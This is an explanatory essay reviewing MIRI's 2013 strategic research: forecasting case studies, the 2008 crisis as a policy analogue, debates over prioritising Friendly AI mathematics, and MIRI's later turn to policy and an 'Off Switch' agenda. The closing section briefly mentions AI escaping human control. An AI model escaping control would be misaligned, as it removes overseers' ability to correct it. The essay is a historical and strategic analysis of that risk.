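- Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of nuclear power plant safety made many small predictions on a specialised subject. It put core-damage accidents at one per 20,000 years of reactor operation, and the accident at Three Mile Island came after about 500, though in a type of reactor the study had not covered.
- Leo Szilard kept his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret from the Nazis, but Sinick thought the danger too obvious for this to count as foresight.
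- Scientists who hid discoveries with military uses seemed a poor guide to the present, when someone else would soon find the same thing. Other worried scientists had campaigned against weapons that were already an immediate threat.
- Nobody could tie long-range Cold War projects, such as mathematics education for Russian children, to the outcome of the war.
- China's one-child policy would have taken many hours of study just to establish whether it did more good than harm.
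- A think tank set up by the Ford Foundation was said to have helped India recover from its 1991 economic crisis. The economist who told the story knew of no papers on it, and another researcher did not reply.

A draft of "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" cited Arrhenius, Szilard and Rasmussen as people who had reasoned usefully about the distant future. Muehlhauser and his co-author, Anna Salamon, cut the paragraph because they had no time to check it. When Sinick later checked the three cases, he found that none was a clear success. This may be the project's most useful result, because it shows how easily people can accept an impressive example until someone looks into it.

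The case studies do not show how often long-range planning works. Sinick, posting on the forum LessWrong as JonahS (2013), listed the candidate cases in *"Can we know what to do about AI?": An Introduction*. Shulman warned that many were famous precisely because someone had been prescient or influential, so the ratio of successes to failures was "almost meaningless". Sinick thought that too strong and replied that he was not simply counting. They agreed that differences between the successes and the failures might be informative, but three finished cases were too few to reveal any.

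### Would policy-makers cope?

In September, MIRI also published initial findings from the second project, on how governments had dealt with comparable problems. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that would make a past case resemble the arrival of AGI. The 2008 financial crisis, which Sinick examined most closely, fits some of them much better than others. The eradication of smallpox, a famous success of global cooperation, fits less well overall.

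| Feature of AGI's arrival | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| The threat may come at a somewhat unpredictable time | Yes, though financial crises recur | No, the disease was thousands of years old |
| The world has very little experience of it | Partly: new in scale more than in kind | Partly: several countries had already eliminated it |
| A good outcome may need difficult global coordination | Fairly close, but the problem was mainly national | Yes, though of a different sort |
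| Preparation may need much careful work in advance | Sinick could not tell | Partly: most of the work came before the campaign |
| Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve it | Weakly: reputations were at stake, but not lives | Partly: success would save the cost of vaccination |
| Failure would be a global disaster, and success a global benefit | Much smaller, but the closest in scale of the main cases | Yes: about 2 million people a year were dying by 1966 |

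Sinick concluded that the decisions behind the crisis were "a small but significant challenge" to the belief that policy-makers will deal with AI risk successfully. The crisis cost Americans an estimated $13 trillion and hurt most businesses and workers, apparently including many people in power. Those people had good reasons to prevent it but failed to recognise the problem and coordinate in time.

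Some of the causes could recur with AI. Senior officials had ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings, which Sinick took as a sign of overconfidence and neglect of unlikely disasters. No existing agency was responsible for some other risks, so nobody dealt with them. Sinick thought people would act if they believed AI was likely to kill them, but those who saw only a small risk might leave the problem to someone else.

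Climate change seemed less useful to MIRI because its worst effects would fall on poor people in poor countries, which gives policy-makers less personal reason to act. A weak response to warming is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a threat to their own lives. But the same argument weakens the 2008 financial crisis as a case study. Some of the financiers involved earned large bonuses, and almost nobody's life was in danger, so bad incentives may explain a failure that would not recur with AGI.

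The choice of cases is another problem. Sinick based his account of the financial crisis on one book, *After the Music Stopped* by Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. MIRI also set climate change aside partly because its expected damage was very small compared with that of AI. Readers who doubted MIRI's own estimate of the danger from AI had little reason to accept this comparison.

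MIRI looked only briefly at two cases that might have changed the overall conclusion. In the Cuban missile crisis, leaders had every personal reason to avoid nuclear war and still made many poor decisions, which would be stronger evidence for pessimism than the 2008 financial crisis. The response to chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, may have been surprisingly fast, which would be evidence for optimism, but Sinick had summarised only the first 100 pages of a book about it. MIRI acknowledged these limits and asked for advice before going further. The 2008 crisis can fairly be read as a reason to doubt that governments will cope, but there is no good estimate of how strong a reason it is.

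### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser returned to long-range forecasting after he moved to Open Philanthropy. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) looked at 100 predictions that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967. A panel of eight experts had judged about 45% of the predictions accurate. Kahn and Wiener appear to have expected 90–95% to come true, which would make them very overconfident, although some of their wording was ambiguous.

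*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) reported on a wider search for predictions made at least ten years ahead. Muehlhauser's main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from them, and he gave seven reasons.

Many predictions were too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988. Some precise ones were hard to check because nobody had kept the right records. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and being right half the time means something very different if they were 50% sure than if they were 90% sure. There was usually no simple forecasting method to compare the predictions with, so nobody could tell whether they had been difficult. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since few exercises included a plan to check the results. When some forecasters did better than others, the studies could seldom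 show why. It was also unclear whether these findings would apply to the forecasts Open Philanthropy made when giving grants.

Sinick had run into several of these obstacles in 2013. Wiener's 1960 warnings were too vague, the story about India could not be checked, and *The Limits to Growth* offered scenarios without probabilities. More research time would have improved the individual histories but could not have supplied probabilities that nobody wrote down at the time. Muehlhauser preferred to address this by making new numerical forecasts and scoring them later, which takes at least ten years.

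### Both questions in late 2026

The forecast dates have since moved much closer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the update's authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is much later, but it too falls within 30 years of Muehlhauser's 2013 post.

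Muehlhauser had allowed for a date that early but warned people not to count on it. That was reasonable, because hardly anyone, including most AI experts, predicted how neural networks would develop from about 2012, as Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI*. The few who did, such as Kurzweil, made other predictions so precise that their methods looked unsound. Later forecasters with good records also missed important steps. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. "Superforecasters", people who consistently win forecasting tournaments, had given it only a 2.3% chance of doing so by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

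People who follow the field closely still disagree by a decade or more about how far away AGI is, so it is debatable whether AI has begun to "taxi" by Fallenstein and Mennen's definition. If the shorter forecasts are right, though, it is about to take off.

Policy-makers have started to respond, but more slowly. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced systems and let the government block dangerous ones. A dedicated regulator would help with a problem that Sinick saw in 2008, when no agency was responsible for some risks. One of the proposals, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take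 18 months to start, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers before then.

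## Why did MIRI put strategic research behind mathematics?

MIRI chose mathematics before most of the work in Muehlhauser's review existed. Its staff spent dozens of hours planning between January and March 2013 and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. They decided to do less public outreach and to make Friendly AI mathematics the main research priority. Muehlhauser explained the decision in MIRI's strategy post that April, the month Yudkowsky's report on the intelligence explosion came out. Sinick's case studies, Grace's study of algorithms and all sixteen expert interviews came later. The small results of 2013 therefore cannot explain the decision, although they did shape MIRI's plans for the strategic research it kept.

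### The case made in April

Muehlhauser gave three reasons for preferring mathematics to strategy. First, good strategic research was hard to buy. Few people had both the knowledge and the analytical ability to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because so little of the existing analysis had been written down. Second, MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of the subject, while FHI was already producing strategic research. Third, mathematics attracted academic attention more easily, because a mathematician with the right background could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's views about AI.

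His evidence on attention came from a four-person workshop in November 2012. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The participants found a partial way around this limit, using a logic that can describe, with arbitrarily small error, the probabilities it assigns to its own sentences. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft within hours of MIRI posting it.

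MIRI needed mathematicians to do more than comment, but the following year was less encouraging. In the technical instalment of MIRI's self-review, Muehlhauser reported that 35 researchers had attended the five workshops of 2013. Almost all were under 30, and only three were assistant professors or more senior faculty. They did less independent work afterwards than he had hoped. He also found that people thinking explicitly about Friendly AI made by far the most progress, while others could work all day on something very similar and produce nothing of value to the theory. This weakens the argument about attention, because a mathematician who did not care about AI risk might take up MIRI's problems but was less likely to make useful progress on them. MIRI had to explain its reasons to make people care, and it had just cut the expository research meant to do that.

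MIRI had cut back on expository work even though it thought its earlier explanations were highly useful. Thousands of people read them on its website, and staff sent them to dozens of new contacts a month. But Muehlhauser doubted that more introductions would add much once Bostrom's book and the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy were out.

Researchers still spent a good share of their time on strategy. Shulman, then on MIRI's staff, was expected to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on it while writing his report.

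### Learning strategy by doing mathematics

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed on putting mathematics ahead of strategic research, but for somewhat different reasons. They explained their reasons to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei on 27 October 2013, in a discussion that Open Philanthropy published. Yudkowsky thought MIRI should solve the problem because civilisation did not seem to be dealing with it and he did not expect that to change. Muehlhauser partly agreed, but he also expected the technical work to improve MIRI's strategy.

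He thought that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to build a Friendly AI. These included how difficult the mathematics and the philosophy would be, whether a company like Google could take over most of the work, and which results would be dangerous to publish. He also wanted to know how many AI designs close to a Friendly one would be worse than an AI indifferent to people. An AI with almost the right values might keep people alive in misery, while an indifferent one would have no reason to.

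On LessWrong he defended this with an example from nanotechnology. People who hadn't studied the subject in detail feared "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume everything. In his view, those who worked through the physics found that this was probably easier to avoid than some of the technology's other dangers, which changed the priorities for anyone trying to make it safe.

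He also hoped that mathematics would attract exceptionally able young people, some of whom would later turn to strategy. His example was Paul Christiano, a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano first became interested because of a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI, then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman and became, in Muehlhauser's opinion, one of the most useful strategists in the field. Muehlhauser suggested that focusing on technical research might be better for strategy in the long run than focusing on strategy itself.

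One case is weak evidence for that, and it depended on 200 hours of conversation with one of the few people who had the necessary knowledge. A second case has since strengthened the argument. Nate Soares taught himself from MIRI's list of recommended mathematics courses, attended a workshop in 2013 and joined the staff in April 2014. He later ran the institute and became one of its main public voices on what governments should do about AI.

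Steinhardt was not convinced that mathematicians had the best mix of skills for the problem. He also questioned Yudkowsky's belief that developers must design an AI to be safe from the ground up. He thought that the more safety research was done, the later developers could add safety. Building it in from the start would need the least technical work but much more outreach, because someone would have to persuade the developers. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, similarly doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained parts that nobody fully understood, such as a neural network for vision.

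Steinhardt made a good point about outreach. Yudkowsky told the meeting that he had little hope of handing safety results to an ordinary AGI project at the last moment, and that the builders would need to have taken the danger seriously all along. If he was right, MIRI's mathematics could help only if someone also persuaded AGI builders of the danger, and MIRI was relying on FHI and others to do that.

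### Wei Dai's objections

A more detailed challenge came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, whom Muehlhauser had consulted during the planning. The exchange took place on LessWrong around 2 September 2013, in the comments on Dai's *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012). Dai had argued there that even a team set up to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible could do harm. Its members might become overconfident, cling to theories they had spent years on, or leave and use what they had learned to build AGI themselves.

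By 2013 Dai thought that MIRI's mathematics probably did more harm than good, because it might bring AGI closer and draw people into building it. He could not understand why MIRI promoted this work while making "almost no efforts" to interest people in strategy. Muehlhauser replied that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy. Dai accepted that he had missed much of this because he read LessWrong more than MIRI's blog. He then asked why MIRI did not post its strategy work where people would discuss it, since one piece had drawn 11 comments on LessWrong and none on the blog.

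They also disagreed about how much effort strategic research took. Dai found it fairly easy to write up his own ideas, and readers liked them. Muehlhauser thought that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of those ideas. By that standard, even large projects produced little. He was not sure that Bostrom's book, after years of work, contained anything new to insiders, and he thought that neither Yudkowsky's report nor Grace's study had any new strategic insights. Muehlhauser wanted research to find things the insiders did not know, while Dai wanted it to give everyone else something to build on. Dai's standard was better suited to MIRI's hope of getting other researchers involved.

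Dai also thought it "crazy" that Yudkowsky and Shulman had written down so little of what they had worked out. Outsiders couldn't check their reasoning, which made it a poor guide even for MIRI's own decisions. Muehlhauser agreed that this was a problem but said he had tried many times to solve it. Higher pay would not have made either man write faster. Paying other people to talk to them and write up the results had mostly failed unless Muehlhauser did the writing himself, and he also had to run the institute. The few others who could do it, such as Nick Beckstead at FHI, were busy with other valuable work. Yudkowsky's time had competing uses too, such as his Harry Potter fan fiction, which was the most common answer when Muehlhauser asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI.

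This is a convincing account of why MIRI could not get its experts to write, but it supports Dai's conclusion. If the insiders were not going to publish, others would have to work out the strategy again from public material, and Dai suggested that MIRI hold strategy workshops to help them. Muehlhauser doubted that many people could rediscover what the insiders knew. He may have been right, but nobody outside could test this while the knowledge remained private.

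Dai objected that attracting academics more easily is a reason to prefer mathematics only if their attention does about as much good there as it would in strategy. Muehlhauser put off discussing this until Dai's visit a few days later. Earlier in the thread, Muehlhauser had asked whether an AI built with 120 points of safety effort wouldn't be better than one built with 40. Dai answered that it might be worse, because an AI with nearly the right values could be more terrible than an indifferent one, a possibility that had interested Muehlhauser himself. Muehlhauser accepted that the question needed more analysis.

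Dai had the stronger argument in 2013, although his fear about speeding up AGI now looks exaggerated. Developers built the strongest AI systems by training large neural networks, and MIRI's work on self-reference in logic probably did little to help them. Muehlhauser's claim that the mathematics would inform strategy was also untested. When Dai asked what strategic information the workshops had produced, Muehlhauser answered "Very little so far" and pointed out that they had only recently begun.

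The thread did lead to one experiment, in which Muehlhauser agreed to lower his standards because a rough sketch could start a useful debate with much less effort than a carefully referenced article. He posted "Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI", on whether making people cleverer would improve the chances of a good outcome, and later counted it among the review's fourteen short posts. It drew 26 comments, but several disputed a link about atheism and high IQ. Muehlhauser explained that setting out all his evidence for it would have taken many hours. He soon concluded that the experiment had apparently failed, although another participant had found the post useful.

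### What the hours bought

In MIRI's review of its strategic work, Muehlhauser gave rough costs for each format. Multiplying them by the year's output gives these totals:

| Format | Published in 2013 | Staff time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert interview | 16 | "only a few hours" | about 50–80 hours, at 3–5 hours each |
| Short analysis post | 14 | 5–25 hours | 70–350 hours |
| Long analysis post | 9 | 10–60 hours | 90–540 hours |

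The 23 posts together took between 160 and 890 hours, or about 4 to 22 weeks of one person's full-time work. The total was probably well inside that range, since the posts can't all have been unusually quick or all unusually slow.

The mathematics took more time. The paper on tiling agents alone took a technical researcher about two months. The four one-week workshops of 2013 took 43 person-weeks if everyone stayed to the end, and the five people who attended all of the three-week workshop in April added another 15. Most of the participants were not MIRI employees, so most of this was not staff time. Still, the analysis posts were a small effort by comparison. MIRI had enough hours to produce more of them, but it was short of people who could write them well.

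Muehlhauser concluded that interviews were a highly efficient way to reach some of his goals. But his figures compare the costs of the formats, not their value, and they leave out the time of the experts who answered the questions. An interview can bring out what an expert already knows and start a working relationship, but it could not have produced Grace's comparison of algorithms across six fields.

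### The plans for 2014 and their results

The review changed MIRI's view of exposition more than its view of mathematics. Muehlhauser now thought that explaining existing ideas was usually more valuable per hour than doing new strategic research, because MIRI and FHI had a large backlog of finished work that nobody had explained clearly. In April 2013 he had doubted that more exposition was worthwhile, but the two positions are compatible because he had meant basic introductions that 20 or more people could write. He reworded the strategy post to make this clear after Dai pointed out the apparent inconsistency. The new plan was still closer to what Dai had wanted.

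For 2014, Muehlhauser planned at least four interviews a month, up from fewer than three in the second half of 2013. He would choose expository topics by talking to intelligent critics from groups that MIRI wanted to influence, such as AI researchers and very large donors. After writing a reply to their objections, he would go back to them to see which objections remained. This was a good idea because it could have measured the effect of the writing as well as guiding it.

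MIRI would also publish short descriptions of open research questions for others to study. Graduate students, though not professors, were asking for these, and some of their supervisors said that ready-made proposals would save them time. Conversations with FHI had already helped lead Beckstead to write a philosophy dissertation on the importance of the far future. MIRI would hold most of the descriptions until *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and would prepare a reading guide to help people finish the book.

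MIRI's 2014 review shows that it easily met its target for interviews. It published 54, or 4.5 a month, but staff had begun nearly all of them in 2013 or early 2014. In February MIRI considered interviews the most efficient format, but halfway through the year it gave them a lower priority because the returns seemed to be diminishing. This may be because MIRI had already spoken to the most useful people.

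Other strategic output fell, as MIRI intended. It published 15 analyses, down from 23 analysis posts the year before, and 5 papers or chapters, down from 12. Two of those five, on embryo selection and the case for Friendly AI, had already appeared in the 2013 inventory. Muehlhauser wrote a guide, "How to study superintelligence strategy". MIRI also ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, but it had not yet assembled the promised guide when he reviewed the year. He reported no results from the planned rounds of discussion with critics.

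Meanwhile, MIRI's full-time technical research staff grew from one at the start of 2014 to four by the time of the 2015 review. MIRI would now continue strategic research only if the work needed little management and was paid for by donations earmarked for it, not by general funds. The main beneficiary was AI Impacts, a project led by Grace that gathers evidence on questions about the future of AI. MIRI planned to keep contributing articles to it until the earmarked money ran out.

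### From mathematics to policy

Technical research remained MIRI's priority for about a decade. The institute changed course during 2023, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change publicly in January 2024. MIRI's main goal was now to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems far better. It would support this goal by explaining its views to a wide audience. Research would continue, but probably at a lower priority than policy and communication.

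Bourgon's main reason was that MIRI thought researchers were very unlikely to learn how to make such AI safe before someone built it. He also saw an opportunity because, since the release of ChatGPT, the public and policy-makers had become much more willing to discuss the risk of human extinction from AI, and serious regulation looked more achievable.

This reversed both the cut to outreach and the priority given to mathematics. MIRI's 2013 choice may still have been reasonable at the time. Campaigners then had to interest politicians in machines that did not exist, whereas by 2024 anyone could try a capable chatbot. Muehlhauser had also hoped that working on Friendly AI would reveal how hard it was. Ten years later MIRI concluded that it was too hard for the time available, although that judgement was based as much on the speed of progress elsewhere in AI as on what MIRI had learned from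 its own research.

Some supporters questioned the change, wondering whether staff hired for their technical ability would be good at politics. A harsher objection was that MIRI would gain little influence over governments but discourage people from doing technical research that might have helped.

MIRI has continued in the new direction. Yudkowsky and Soares made its case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its governance researchers have drawn up an agenda for what they call an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt advanced AI development on demand. Governments would need to be able to monitor the most advanced projects, evaluate their systems and enforce restrictions on them. The researchers argue that these abilities would also help against terrorism and international instability, so a government might want them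 even if it doubted that AI could escape human control. This work is strategic research by Muehlhauser's 2013 definition, and MIRI now puts it ahead of mathematics.
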